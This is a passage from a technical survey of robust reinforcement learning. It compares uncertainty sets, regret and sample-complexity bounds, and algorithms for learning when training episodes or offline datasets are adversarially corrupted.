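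The reason is that robust values differ less from one another. When an adversary can divert the learner to the worst state at every step, the gap between any two robust values is at most min(H, 1/ρ), as the previous section showed. If the learner misjudges the probability of reaching a state, the resulting error in value is at most the error in probability times that gap.

This enters the regret bound through the variance of the next state's value. Summed over all steps of K episodes, these variances are at most of order min(H, 1/ρ)·HK, compared with H²K in the ordinary problem. The bound also uses the sum, over all steps played, of one divided by the number of earlier tries of the same combination of step, state and action. There are HSA such combinations, and each contributes about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows logarithmically. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most of the order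 of the square root of the product of the two sums, √(min(H, 1/ρ)·HK × HSA).

The robust learner needs fewer episodes for the same ε, but the robust problem has smaller values. When the lowest value is zero and ρ = 0.1, no policy can have a robust value above 10, whereas ordinary values can reach 20. An error of 1% of the largest possible value is therefore 0.2 in the ordinary problem and 0.1 in the robust problem. At this relative accuracy, the ordinary learner needs 8,000/0.04 = 200,000 times SA episodes and the robust learner needs 4,000/0.01 = 400,000 times SA. A larger radius thus reduces the number of episodes needed for a given absolute accuracy but increases the number needed for a given relative accuracy.

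### What each kind of data requires

A learner that can freely query a simulator, also called a generative model, does not need to explore, as Chen and colleagues note. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) reports that a 2022 bound on the samples needed for total variation sets was of order S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), where γ is the discount factor. In 2023, Shi and co-authors reduced this to min(H_γ, 1/ρ)·H_γ²SA/ε², where H_γ = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, and proved a matching lower bound. With ten states, γ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, the leading terms shrink by a factor of 400. Their result settled the order of the number of samples needed with free queries and showed that robustness under total variation need not require more data than ordinary learning.

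The formula of Shi and co-authors looks the same as that of OPROVI-TV, but the units differ. Shi and co-authors count single transitions, and their kernel is the same at every step. Lu and colleagues count episodes of H transitions, but their kernel may change from step to step, so they have H times as many rows to estimate.

For fixed datasets, Blanchet and co-authors (2023) obtained a bound of order C·H⁴S²A/ε². The coefficient C measures how well the data cover what the best robust policy may meet under the kernels in the uncertainty set. If a log contains many records from the bad state of the hard example, C is moderate and the problem is solvable. A log of ordinary training episodes has none, so the bound gives no guarantee. Offline learning therefore avoids support shift only if the data already include the states that the best robust policy may reach.

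| Data | Requirement for accuracy ε, up to logarithms | Condition | The hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free queries (Shi and co-authors) | min(H_γ, 1/ρ)·H_γ²SA/ε² transitions | None | Solvable |
| Fixed dataset (Blanchet and co-authors) | C·H⁴S²A/ε² | The data cover the relevant states | Solvable if the log includes the bad state |
| Interaction (Lu and colleagues) | No number is enough in general | None | Unsolvable |
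| Interaction (Lu and colleagues) | min(H, 1/ρ)·H²SA/ε² episodes | Some state has robust value zero | Excluded by the condition |

### Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets

Ghosh and colleagues (2025) avoid the zero-value assumption by defining their uncertainty sets with the χ² or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Their algorithm still estimates the kernel, plans optimistically for the worst case and plays the resulting policy. Under either divergence, a next state that is impossible in training stays impossible throughout the set, so the original hard example can no longer arise. This narrows the guarantee, which does not cover a deployed environment where such a state occurs.

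A harder test is the variant in which training leads from the good state to the bad one with a tiny probability δ. Under χ² with radius σ, the adversary can raise this probability to about δ + √(σδ). With δ equal to one in a million and σ = 0.25, that is about one in 2,000, compared with one in ten under total variation with ρ = 0.1. The learner needs about 1/δ episodes to see the bad state, and its total loss by then is at most of order √(σδ)/δ = √(σ/δ). Over K = 1/δ episodes this is √(σK), which is compatible with regret growing like √K.

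A KL constraint limits the adversary much less. With the same δ and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad state to about 1.2%, more than ten thousand times its training probability. A learner would keep losing at that rate until it had seen the state often enough to choose a good action there.

The bounds of Ghosh and colleagues reflect this difference. They count single steps instead of episodes, and up to logarithms they are:

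| Set | Enough for accuracy ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| χ² | H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² | H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² |
| KL | H⁵·exp(2H²)·SA/(P_min·ε²) | H⁵SA/(P_min·ε²) |

Ghosh and colleagues write that rarely visited states affect neither the KL nor the χ² set. The calculation above supports this for χ², but their own lower bound for KL contains 1/P_min, where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy encounters in the nominal environment. A one-in-a-million transition can therefore multiply the number of samples required by a million, so the curse of support shift still appears in the KL bound as the factor 1/P_min. The KL upper bound also contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 10³⁴⁷ for H = 20, so it shows that learning is possible without giving a usable number of samples.

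The χ² result is much stronger, but it can be optimal, as claimed, only for radii that are not close to zero. At σ = 0, the set contains only the nominal kernel, and the problem is ordinary online learning, for which the best algorithms need about H³SA/ε² episodes, or H⁴SA/ε² steps. A lower bound of H⁵SA/ε² steps therefore cannot hold for radii close to zero. The learner also needs more data as σ grows, because rare states matter more to the worst case, whereas under total variation it needs less.

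### Robust Q-learning from a single stream of data

All the methods above except the one from Jiao and Li store an estimate of the kernel or use one in their analysis. A table of transition probabilities has S²A entries, which is a billion for 10,000 states and 10 actions. Q-learning stores only one number for each state and action, or 100,000 in this example. After each transition, it moves the number for the state and action it started from a little towards the observed reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state.

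This update fails for a robust objective because the observed next states come from the nominal kernel, so their average value is the nominal average. Jiao and Li (March 2025, latest revision October 2026) replace some of the observed next states before the update. Their algorithm imitates the worst kernel under total variation by finding a threshold value and redirecting observations above it to a fixed state. In the running example with ρ = 0.1, 100 tries of risky give about 80 good outcomes. Redirecting 10 of them to the bad state leaves 70, which matches the worst-case average of 0.7. The algorithm chooses which observations to redirect using value estimates from an earlier stage, so the choice does not depend on the estimates it is currently updating.

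Up to logarithms, the length of the data stream that the algorithm needs is

1/(μ_min·ε²·(1 − γ)³·max(1 − γ, ρ)) + t_mix/(μ_min·(1 − γ)).

Here μ_min is the smallest long-run share of steps that any state-action pair receives, and t_mix is the time the stream takes to settle into its long-run pattern. With γ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, the main term is half that of ordinary Q-learning, the same saving as for OPROVI-TV. This term is still 1/(1 − γ), or 20, times the optimal rate for free queries. Earlier work has shown that ordinary Q-learning cannot avoid this factor, and Jiao and Li think that robust Q-learning cannot either, but do not prove it.

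Jiao and Li contrast their bound with an earlier one for single streams of data, which grows like 1/μ_min⁹ and 1/ε³. The earlier bound was for χ² sets, so the two are not directly comparable, but the new bound grows far more slowly as coverage (μ_min) falls and the accuracy target (ε) tightens.

A fixed policy generates the stream, so the algorithm does no exploring. Since the shares of all SA pairs add up to 1, 1/μ_min is at least SA, and it is much larger if the policy rarely visits some pairs. In the hard example the stream never includes the bad state, so μ_min is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. The method saves memory, but it still depends on data that already cover every state and action.

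### Where the samples come from

The theorems differ in how much of the nominal kernel can be learned from the data, but they all assume that the data come from that kernel. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines a query to a generative model as an independent draw from the true transition kernel. Lu and colleagues assume that every transition in an episode follows the training kernel, and Jiao and Li assume the same of their data stream.

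The proofs rely on this when they bound estimation error. The bonus of OPROVI-TV accounts for chance variation in a finite number of genuine tries and shrinks as that number grows. If an adversary changed 30 of 80 recorded successes into failures, as in the tampered log of the first section, the number of tries would still be 100. The main term of the bonus would rise by only a quarter, from 0.4/√100 to 0.5/√100 before constants and logarithms. The estimate would be wrong by 0.3, and the radius ρ could make up for such an error only by coincidence, because the learner centers the uncertainty set on the kernel it estimates from its records.

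## Exploring while some training episodes are corrupted

An online learner's estimates determine which actions it tries next, so an adversary who falsifies a few early episodes can also influence what data the learner collects later. Lykouris and colleagues study an online setting in which an adversary corrupts C of K episodes, the learner does not know C, and performance is measured by clean regret. If the adversary makes a good action fail in one episode, the failure itself adds no clean regret, but the choices the learner makes because of it can.

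### How an optimistic learner breaks

Suppose the learner in the running example knows that safe yields 0.6 and plays 10,000 episodes. An optimistic learner chooses risky as long as its upper estimate, the observed success rate plus a bonus, exceeds 0.6. Let the bonus be √(18/n) after n tries of risky, where 18 is close to the standard choice of 2 ln K. Without an adversary, the success rate settles near 0.8 and the learner loses almost no reward.

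Now the adversary makes the first 50 tries of risky fail. The success rate is 0 and the bonus is √(18/50) = 0.6, so the upper estimate no longer exceeds the value of safe. The learner switches to safe, which yields no data about risky, so it never corrects its estimate. It loses 0.2 in each of the remaining 9,950 episodes, for a total of 1,990, or about 40 per corrupted episode.

A bonus that grows with time, √(2 ln t/n) in episode t, makes the learner occasionally retry the risky action. But an optimistic learner's choice is fully determined by its past data, so the adversary can predict each retry and make it fail. Fifty failures keep the learner on the safe action until about episode 8,100, by which time it has lost about 1,600 in reward.

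In general, about 5.6 ln K corrupted episodes are enough to keep this learner on safe for nearly all K episodes. When K is one million, 77 corrupted episodes are enough, and the clean regret is almost 200,000. A corruption budget that grows only logarithmically with K can make regret grow in proportion to K.

### A larger bonus for a known budget

The learner has a simple fix if it knows an upper limit c on the number of corrupted episodes. Among n observations between 0 and 1, c false ones can shift the average by at most c/n, so the learner adds c/n to its bonus. After 50 false failures, the upper estimate for risky is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the learner keeps playing it. Later successes raise the average, and the extra term still covers the error from the false failures. For longer episodes, Lykouris and colleagues add cH²/n.

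This tolerance increases regret even when no episodes are corrupted. Suppose risky succeeded only 40% of the time, so that safe was better by 0.2. The ordinary learner would drop risky after about 450 tries, with a regret of 90. A learner prepared for 50 corrupted episodes would need about 880 tries and have a regret of 176, and one prepared for 500 would need about 3,800 tries and have a regret of 762. In this example, each corrupted episode the learner prepares for adds between 1.3 and 1.7 to its regret, whether or not it occurs.

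If C exceeds c, the guarantee no longer holds. Lykouris and colleagues note that setting c = √(T/(SA)), where T = HK is the total number of steps, keeps regret at the ordinary order √(SAT) for every smaller C. However, this tolerance adds regret in every problem, including easy ones where regret could otherwise grow only logarithmically. Their main algorithm is meant to avoid this added regret.

### Why uniform elimination fails

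Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) used action elimination to counter corruption in multi-armed bandits, which are problems with a single state. The learner keeps a set of actions that its data have not ruled out and picks among them uniformly at random. Each remaining action then gets at least 1/A of the tries, and the adversary cannot predict which action the learner will pick.

When episodes have several steps, this method fails even without an adversary. Lykouris and colleagues prove this with a "combination lock", a chain of H states with a reward of 1 at the end. In each state, one of the A actions leads to the next state and all others lead to a dead end. A learner that picks actions uniformly reaches the reward with probability A^(−H), which is about one in a million for two actions and H = 20.

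The learner can't rule out any wrong actions until it opens the lock. In a twin environment with the same transitions but no reward anywhere, every action is optimal, so a sound elimination rule must keep them all. Until the learner opens the lock, it observes the same things in both environments, so it must keep all actions in the real lock until then too. The expected regret is therefore at least K/8 for any K up to A^H/4. With A = 2 and H = 20, that is at least 32,768 over 262,144 episodes.

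An optimistic learner solves the lock quickly. Once it finds that an action leads to a dead end, it prefers the untried action and gets one state further.

### Layers of learners

SuperVIsed.C, the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, combines optimism with elimination. It runs about log₂ T optimistic learners, called layers, in parallel. Each layer ℓ has its own dataset, which each episode enters with probability below 2^(−ℓ). If 2^ℓ is at least C, the expected number of corrupted episodes in that dataset is at most 1, and with high probability the actual number is at most logarithmic. A slightly larger bonus is enough to account for them. For C = 77, the condition 2^ℓ ≥ C holds from layer 7 upwards, because 2⁷ = 128.

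This protection depends on the adversary committing to its corruption before the random draw, though it sees the probabilities with which the learner will act. An adversary who saw the draw first could use all 77 corruptions on layer 7's episodes.

Before each episode, the algorithm goes through the layers from the most tolerant down:

1. Layer ℓ receives from layer ℓ + 1 a list of permitted actions for every state and step. The top layer permits everything.
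2. It computes upper and lower estimates of each action's worth, once from its own data with a slightly enlarged bonus and once from everyone's data with a bonus that allows for 2^ℓ corrupted episodes. It keeps the tighter of the two.
3. Its policy takes the permitted action with the highest upper estimate.
4. It strikes off every action whose upper estimate lies below another action's lower estimate, and passes the shortened list to layer ℓ − 1.

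The less tolerant layers learn faster, but they can choose only among actions that every more tolerant layer still lists as possibly optimal. The algorithm rebuilds the lists before each episode, so it never eliminates an action permanently. The shared data in item 2 limit how long layers with corrupted estimates can keep playing a bad action, because each play adds to the data that the more tolerant layers use to evaluate that action.

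Suppose the adversary makes the first 77 tries of risky fail in a run of a million episodes. The low layers switch to safe. Layer 7 has almost no corrupted data and plays risky whenever it acts. After about 690 tries, its bonus has shrunk to 0.2 and its lower estimate for risky reaches 0.6. It then eliminates safe, and all lower layers have to play risky. If layer 7 acted in one episode out of 128, this would take about 88,000 episodes and the learner would lose about 18,000 in reward, compared with almost 200,000 for the optimistic learner. The actual schedule gives layer 7 fewer episodes than that, so the correction takes longer.

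The schedule must also solve a problem that does not arise in bandits. A fast layer may reach states that a tolerant layer's own policy would never reach, so the tolerant layer has no data there with which to correct it. Every episode therefore starts in layer 1, and at each step control passes from the current layer ℓ to a more tolerant layer n with probability 2^(−(n−ℓ))/(2nH). With H = 10, control passes from layer 1 to layer 3 at a given step with probability 1/240. Control never returns to a less tolerant layer within an episode, and the episode's data go to the layer that acts last. Tolerant layers thus sometimes take over in states that fast layers reached, and learn the values of those states.

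### Reading the regret bound

With high probability, the regret of SuperVIsed.C is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

C · min{H³√(SAT), H⁴G} + H⁶(S²A·C + SA·C²).

The √(SAT) term is the usual regret from learning, and no algorithm can improve its dependence on S, A and T, even without corruption. The factor C comes from the slow correction, because a layer that can withstand C corruptions gets only about one episode in C and so takes about C times as long to learn.

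In easy problems, the gap complexity G replaces the square-root term. An action's gap is the loss from playing it once and acting optimally afterwards. G is the sum of H/gap over all suboptimal state-action pairs, plus H² divided by the smallest positive gap for each optimal pair. In the running example, safe has a gap of 0.2 and contributes 2/0.2 = 10, and each optimal pair contributes 4/0.2 = 20. G does not depend on K, so for a fixed C the regret grows only logarithmically in K.

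The S²A·C term is part of what estimating transitions adds to the bound, again multiplied by C. The C² term arises because the bonus on the shared data already includes an allowance of order C, which the slow correction multiplies by C again.

No learner can lose more than T in total, so the bound is informative only while C is below about √(T/(SA)). For fixed S, A and H, this limit grows like √K, so the share of corrupted episodes it allows shrinks towards zero as training gets longer. In an extension to large state spaces, where rewards and transitions are linear in d features, the limit is lower, about T^(1/4).

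Even when C is small, the theorem describes how regret scales but does not give a useful numerical bound. With four states, two actions, H = 2, a million episodes and C = 1, the product of H³√(SAT) and the squared logarithm in the full theorem is about 6.7 million, while a learner in the example can lose at most 200,000.

### Why regret must grow with C

Some dependence on C is unavoidable, even for a learner that knows the budget. Suppose risky succeeds with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.4 in another. The adversary lowers the 0.8 to 0.4 for the first C episodes and does nothing in the other environment, so the learner can't tell the two apart during those episodes. If it plays risky with probability q in an episode, it loses 0.2(1 − q) in the environment where risky is better and 0.2q in the other. These losses sum to 0.2 per episode and 0.2C over the C episodes, so the clean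 regret is 0.1C or more in at least one environment.

Wu and co-authors (2021) proved a general lower bound that grows linearly in C. A linear lower bound also holds for the harsher comparison with each episode's own best policy. Lykouris and colleagues describe an example with H separate choices in a row, where the adversary rewards only the action the learner is least likely to pick. With two actions, the learner misses the reward at least half the time and loses at least CH/2 over C episodes.

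The regret caused by corruption can grow in proportion to the number of unknown parameters. In linear bandits, which are single-step problems whose reward is linear in d features, Bogunovic and co-authors proved a lower bound of order dC. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) reports an algorithm whose corruption term matches this bound.

### From multiplicative to additive dependence

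Later work tried to close the gap between C√K + C² and the unavoidable √K + C. Chen and colleagues obtained a bound in which C no longer multiplies √K. They treat each policy as a single option and never discard any. A policy that looks bad is tried less often in the next epoch. Because the epochs grow longer, a policy that the adversary made look bad early on gets another chance once the corrupted records carry little weight.

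Estimating each policy's value separately would take far too many episodes, so Chen and colleagues estimate all the values from the same data. The number of episodes needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. For ten states, two actions and H = 10, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 69. However, the method is not computationally efficient.

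Chen and colleagues write C^r for the summed changes to rewards and C^p for the summed changes to transitions. Their first algorithm has regret of order √K + (1 + C^p)(C^p + C^r), and the first term is smaller when policies differ clearly in value. Their second algorithm withstands an adversary that acts after seeing the learner's chosen policy, or even each action, and has regret of order √K + (C^p + C^r)². Both bounds contain a squared corruption term, so they become uninformative when the corruption reaches the order of √K.

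In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert achieve √K + C regret without knowing C. They start from algorithms that need an assumed corruption level θ, such as the optimistic learner with the enlarged bonus. If the true C is at most θ, that learner's regret is of order √(SAK) + S²A + SAθ, ignoring powers of H and logarithms. Because these algorithms may fail if θ is too low and waste episodes if it is too high, they run several copies with different levels and pick one at random for each episode.

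Wei and colleagues choose among the copies by regret balancing, a technique from earlier work on algorithm selection. It divides the episodes so that the copies' guaranteed regrets stay about equal, and it drops a copy whose rewards fall further behind the others than its guarantee allows. Lykouris and colleagues also run learners with different tolerances, but their tolerant layers must correct the fast ones state by state. Wei and colleagues compare whole algorithms by the rewards they collect, which is enough to find a suitable θ without multiplying √K by C.

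In between, Zhang and co-authors obtained a bound of √((1+C)K), which is informative for any C below K but multiplies C by K under the root. The table compares the four bounds for a million episodes, leaving out S, A, H and logarithms and treating C as the same quantity in each. "None" means the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, which here is one unit per episode.

| Bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
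|---|---|---|---|
| C√K + C² (Lykouris and colleagues) | 110,000 | None | None |
| √K + C² (Chen and colleagues) | 11,000 | None | None |
| √((1+C)K) (Zhang and co-authors) | 10,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| √K + C (Wei and colleagues) | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

The papers define C differently. If the adversary lowers risky's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.799 in every one of a million episodes, Lykouris and colleagues count a million corrupted episodes, so their bound guarantees nothing. Wei and colleagues sum the changes to one-step evaluations and multiply by H, which gives only 2,000, so √K + C is about 3,000.

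Additive dependence on the corruption level C is harder to achieve for linear MDPs. Wei and colleagues show that a direct extension of standard algorithms has regret of order √(CK) even if the adversary corrupts only C episodes. They obtain √K + C in this setting only with a computationally inefficient algorithm.

### Comparing with the best policy under corruption

The bounds so far compare the learner with the best policy for the clean environment. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) instead compares it with the best fixed policy for the sequence of environments the learner meets, including corrupted episodes. The paper uses losses instead of rewards, and the adversary may choose the losses freely in every episode. Only changes to transitions count towards the budget C^P, and the regret is of order √K + C^P.

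The two definitions can compare the learner to different policies. If the adversary makes risky fail in 30% of all episodes, risky earns 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on average and safe earns 0.6. A learner that always plays safe then has zero regret by the definition of Jin and colleagues, but its clean regret is 0.2 per episode.

Their C^P also differs from the earlier budgets because it sums the distances between each episode's kernel and the single fixed kernel that best fits the whole sequence. If the adversary lowers risky's chance to 0.5 in every episode, the best-fitting kernel is the altered one and C^P is zero, even though risky's chance in the clean environment is still 0.8.

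Jin and colleagues point out that when the clean kernel is the best-fitting one, the two kinds of regret differ by at most the order of the total corruption of losses and transitions. Their result therefore implies the √K + C bound for clean regret. The converse fails, because a learner with low clean regret can still have regret proportional to K when the losses are chosen freely. Jin and colleagues assume an adversary that fixes all its choices before training, so the implied bound does not cover the adversary of Wei and colleagues, which can react to the learner's history.

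Jin and colleagues' algorithm belongs to the mirror descent family, which shifts the policy a little after each episode. Lykouris and colleagues had thought it was unclear how such methods could handle corrupted transitions. These methods estimate the loss in a state by dividing the observed loss by the estimated probability of reaching that state, and corrupted transitions make that probability wrong. To offset the error, Jin and colleagues widen their confidence intervals for transitions by a term of order C^P/n and add a bonus that makes each state look slightly better than the data suggest. Because they do not know which episodes are corrupted, they add the bonus in a limited number of episodes, chosen so that the total matches C^P. A further procedure removes the need to know C^P.

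*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) studies MDPs with fixed but unknown transitions, where the adversary can alter only the losses. The corruption level C is the expected sum, over all steps, of the largest change to any loss. If the losses are drawn from a fixed distribution and then corrupted, regret is of order U + √(UC), where U is proportional to 1/gap and grows only like log²K. With U = 1,000 and C = 100,000, the corruption term √(UC) is 10,000.

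This growth is slower than linear in C, but it does not contradict the lower bound, because Li and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed policy for the altered losses. Converting their result into clean regret can add a term of order C. For arbitrary losses, their bound depends on how difficult the losses were, for example how much they fluctuated around a fixed baseline or changed from one episode to the next. The bound also has a separate term for estimating transitions. Li and colleagues show that such a term is necessary, since unknown transitions alone can cause regret of order √(H²SAK) even if the losses never change.

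| Source | What C measures | Comparison policy | Dependence on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Number of corrupted episodes | Best in the clean environment | C√K + C² |
| Chen and colleagues | Summed changes to rewards and transitions | Best in the clean environment | √K + C² |
| Wei and colleagues | Summed changes to one-step evaluations | Best in the clean environment | √K + C |
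| Jin and colleagues | Summed changes to transitions only | Best fixed policy for the altered sequence | √K + C |
| Li and colleagues | Summed changes to losses only | Best fixed policy for the altered losses | U + √(UC) |

### When the corrupted share stays constant

If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of all episodes, C grows in proportion to K and so does the bound √K + C, so the average loss per episode no longer shrinks to zero. No algorithm can avoid this in every environment. Suppose risky succeeds with probability 0.603 and the adversary makes it fail in a random 1% of episodes. Its observed success rate is then 0.597, the same as in a clean environment where safe is the better choice. The learner can't tell the two environments apart, and in at least one of them it loses an average of 0.0015 or more per episode, however long it trains.

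The upper bound is much looser. Wei and colleagues start from an enlarged-bonus algorithm whose bound multiplies C by SA and by powers of H. With four states and two actions, if the adversary corrupts 1% of episodes, the bound is at least 0.08 per episode, on a scale where the maximum return per episode is 1. With 1,000 states and ten actions, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing, once the adversary corrupts more than one episode in 10,000.

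Changing the comparison policy also does not remove the problem when transitions keep changing. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) notes that the best upper bounds in the corruption literature can become linear in K, which motivates a separate theory for environments that stay partly adversarial. Tian and co-authors (2021) proved that if the adversary can choose every transition in every episode, regret against the best fixed policy is at least of order min{K, √(2^H·K)}. For H = 20, this lower bound is linear in K for about the first million episodes.

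## Two meanings of contamination: a set of transition kernels and a tampered dataset

In the 1960s the statistician Peter Huber studied data that come mostly from one distribution P but occasionally from an unknown distribution Q. If the share from Q is ε, the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. Both literatures on robust reinforcement learning use this contamination model. In work on robust MDPs, the mixture describes the next state in the deployed environment, and authors usually write R for the share from Q. In work on corruption, it describes the records in the learner's dataset, and the share is still called ε.

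### Kernels with a free share R

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, define the R-contamination set for a state s and action a as

U_R(s, a) = { (1 − R)p + Rq : q is any distribution over states },

where p is the nominal row. With probability 1 − R the next state follows the training environment, and with probability R the adversary chooses it. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the set for systems that suffer random perturbations, adversarial attacks or outliers.

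The worst case has a simple formula. Under any row in the set, the average value of the next state is (1 − R) times its average under p plus R times its average under q. The adversary controls only q, and it does most damage by putting all of q on the state with the lowest value, V_min. Therefore

worst-case average = (1 − R) · Σ p(s′)V(s′) + R · V_min.

In the running example, V_min is 0, so the risky action is worth 0.8(1 − R). The safe action is worth 0.6 at every R. The two are equal at R = 0.25, and the safe action is the robust choice for larger R.

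V_min is the lowest value of any state, including states the action could never reach. A robot driving along a ground-floor corridor must therefore plan for a probability R of ending up at the bottom of the stairwell.

The set lies inside the total variation ball of radius R, because each row's distance from p is R times the distance between p and q, which is at most 1. The ball also contains worse rows. Its adversary can take all the probability it moves from the good state, while the contamination adversary has to take the same proportion from every outcome, including the bad one. At a radius of 0.25, risky is worth 0.60 under contamination and 0.55 under total variation. The gap is almost zero for an action that succeeds 99% of the time (0.743 and 0.740) and large for one that succeeds 30% of the time (0.225 and 0.05).

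Wang and Zou note this inclusion but conclude that the total variation set is "less conservative" than their contamination set. The inclusion implies the opposite, because an adversary with more rows to choose from can do at least as much damage. If total variation were defined without the factor of one half, the ball would be milder in the running example (0.675 against 0.60), but it would no longer contain the contamination set.

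### Learning from one observation at a time

The formula leads directly to a learning rule. Wang and Zou treat each observed next state s′ as an estimate of the whole nominal row, with probability 1 on s′ and 0 elsewhere. They then apply the worst-case formula to this estimate. In terms of rewards, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ(1 − R)V(s′) + γR·V_min ],

where α is the step size, V(s′) is the highest Q value in state s′, and V_min is now the lowest current estimate for any state. (Wang and Zou write the problem in costs, so their formula has a maximum in place of V_min.) Setting R = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning.

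A single observation is a very poor estimate of a row, but the errors average out because the worst-case formula is linear in p. With R = 0.25 and 80 successes in 100 tries of risky, each success contributes 0.75 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.60, which equals the worst-case value.

The same shortcut fails for a total variation ball. With ρ = 0.1, a success contributes 0.9 and a failure 0, which gives 0.72 on average, but the true worst case is 0.70. The shortcut instead gives the worst case under contamination with R = 0.1, because the two sets are the same around a single certain outcome. This is why Jiao and Li's total variation method has to redirect selected observations.

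Wang and Zou prove that their Q values converge to the optimal robust values for any discount factor γ below 1. An earlier method by Roy et al. (2017) replaced the uncertainty set with one that did not depend on the unknown nominal kernel, and its convergence proof excluded discount factors close to 1. Wang and Zou's bound on the number of samples matches, up to a constant, the ordinary Q-learning bound they compare it with, and both grow as 1/(1 − γ)⁵.

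### The robust policy is an ordinary policy with a shorter view

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) prove in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* that the optimal robust policy for the contamination set is also optimal in an ordinary MDP with the same rewards, the nominal kernel and the smaller discount factor γ(1 − R).

A short proof starts from the robust Bellman equation,

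V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) Σ p(s′)V(s′) + γR·V_min }.

The last term is the same for every state and action. Let W be the optimal value function of the ordinary MDP with discount factor γ(1 − R), let W_min be its lowest value, and try V = W + c for some constant c. The constant adds γ(1 − R)c through the second term and γRc through the third, together γc. The right-hand side is then W(s) + γc + γR·W_min. This equals W(s) + c if

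c = γR·W_min / (1 − γ).

The robust Bellman equation has only one solution, so W + c is the robust value function. Adding a constant to every state's value changes the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action in each state is the same in both problems. Wang, Ho and Petrik prove this by applying the two Bellman updates repeatedly. The last line of their proof omits a factor of γR from the constant, but this does not affect the policy.

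With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the reduced discount factor is 0.891. When comparing actions, the planner then weights a reward 20 steps away by about 0.10 instead of 0.82. The adversary is equally likely to send the learner to the worst state whatever the learner does, so it affects the learner's choices only by making distant plans less likely to be carried through.

The running example has no discounting, but the same mechanism applies, with a discount factor of 1 − R. Safe overtakes risky only because it gives its reward one step earlier. If safe instead led with certainty to a state worth 0.6, it would be worth 0.6(1 − R) and would not overtake risky at 0.8(1 − R) for any R. Under a total variation ball that allows new next states, safe would be worth 0.6(1 − ρ) and risky 0.8 − ρ, so safe would win for ρ above 0.5. The contamination set therefore favors actions that give rewards early, but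 not actions that are reliable.

Wang, Ho and Petrik present the result as a sign that the set is of limited use. The result also helps in practice, because an ordinary learner with a smaller discount factor can find the robust policy without tracking V_min. In the example with γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, lowering the discount factor to 0.891 reduces 1/(1 − γ)⁵ from 10 billion to about 65,000.

The equivalence requires the same R everywhere. If a designer used a larger R for actions whose effects she trusted less, the last term of the Bellman equation would differ between actions, and the proof would fail.

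### A dataset with a false share ε

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies the offline problem from the first section, in which an adversary may inspect the clean log of N records before replacing a fraction ε of them.

This adversary is stronger than Huber's because it chooses which records to change. Suppose it wants to discredit risky, which has 80 successes in 100 records, and ε is 0.1. If each record became a failure with probability 0.1, about 72 successes would remain. An adversary who picks the records can turn 10 successes into failures, leaving 70. The corresponding success rates, 0.72 and 0.70, are the worst-case values of risky under a contamination set and a total variation ball of size 0.1, respectively.

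| What the adversary changes | Every outcome in proportion | Outcomes of its choice | Better action when safe looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed environment | 0.8(1 − R); equal to safe at R = 0.25 | 0.8 − ρ; equal to safe at ρ = 0.2 | Safe |
| Records of risky | 0.8(1 − ε); equal to safe at ε = 0.25 | 0.8 − ε; equal to safe at ε = 0.2 | Risky |

Altering 20 of the 100 records brings risky down to 0.60, level with safe. Altering 21 brings it to 0.59 and reverses the ranking.

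The adversary may need to corrupt far less than 21% of the whole log. If the 100 records of risky belong to a log of 2,000 records spread equally over 20 state-action pairs, 21 records are about 1% of the log.

### Robust regression and coverage

Zhang and colleagues assume a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case d = SA. Their method, robust least-squares value iteration, works backwards from the last step:

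1. Split the log at random into H parts, one for each step.
2. For every record in the part for step h, add the recorded reward to the estimated value of the recorded next state.
3. Fit these totals as a linear function of the features, using a regression method that tolerates a fraction ε of arbitrary records.
4. Subtract a penalty if the data cover the states and actions unevenly.
5. In every state, choose the action with the highest result, and continue with step h − 1.

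The regression in item 3 limits the influence of any small group of records. If one in 100 rewards were a million instead of a value between 0 and 1, the plain average would be about 10,000, while a robust estimate would barely move. But robust regression cannot detect a success that the adversary has rewritten as a failure, because it looks the same as a genuine failure.

How much damage remains depends on coverage. For a table, let ξ be the share of records that belong to the rarest state-action pair. (In the general linear case, ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix.) If ξ is positive, the method needs no penalty. When the noise in the rewards is no larger than H, the policy's shortfall is at most of order

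H^(5/2)·poly(d)/(ξ√N) + H³ε/ξ,

where poly(d) is some power of d. More data reduce the first term towards zero but leave the second unchanged. The ratio ε/ξ is the false share among the rarest pair's records if the adversary spends its whole budget there.

Since ξ is at most 1/d, the second term is at least of order H³dε. Ignoring constants, with 20 state-action pairs (d = 20) and H = 10, this term is below the largest possible return of 10 only if fewer than about one record in 2,000 is false.

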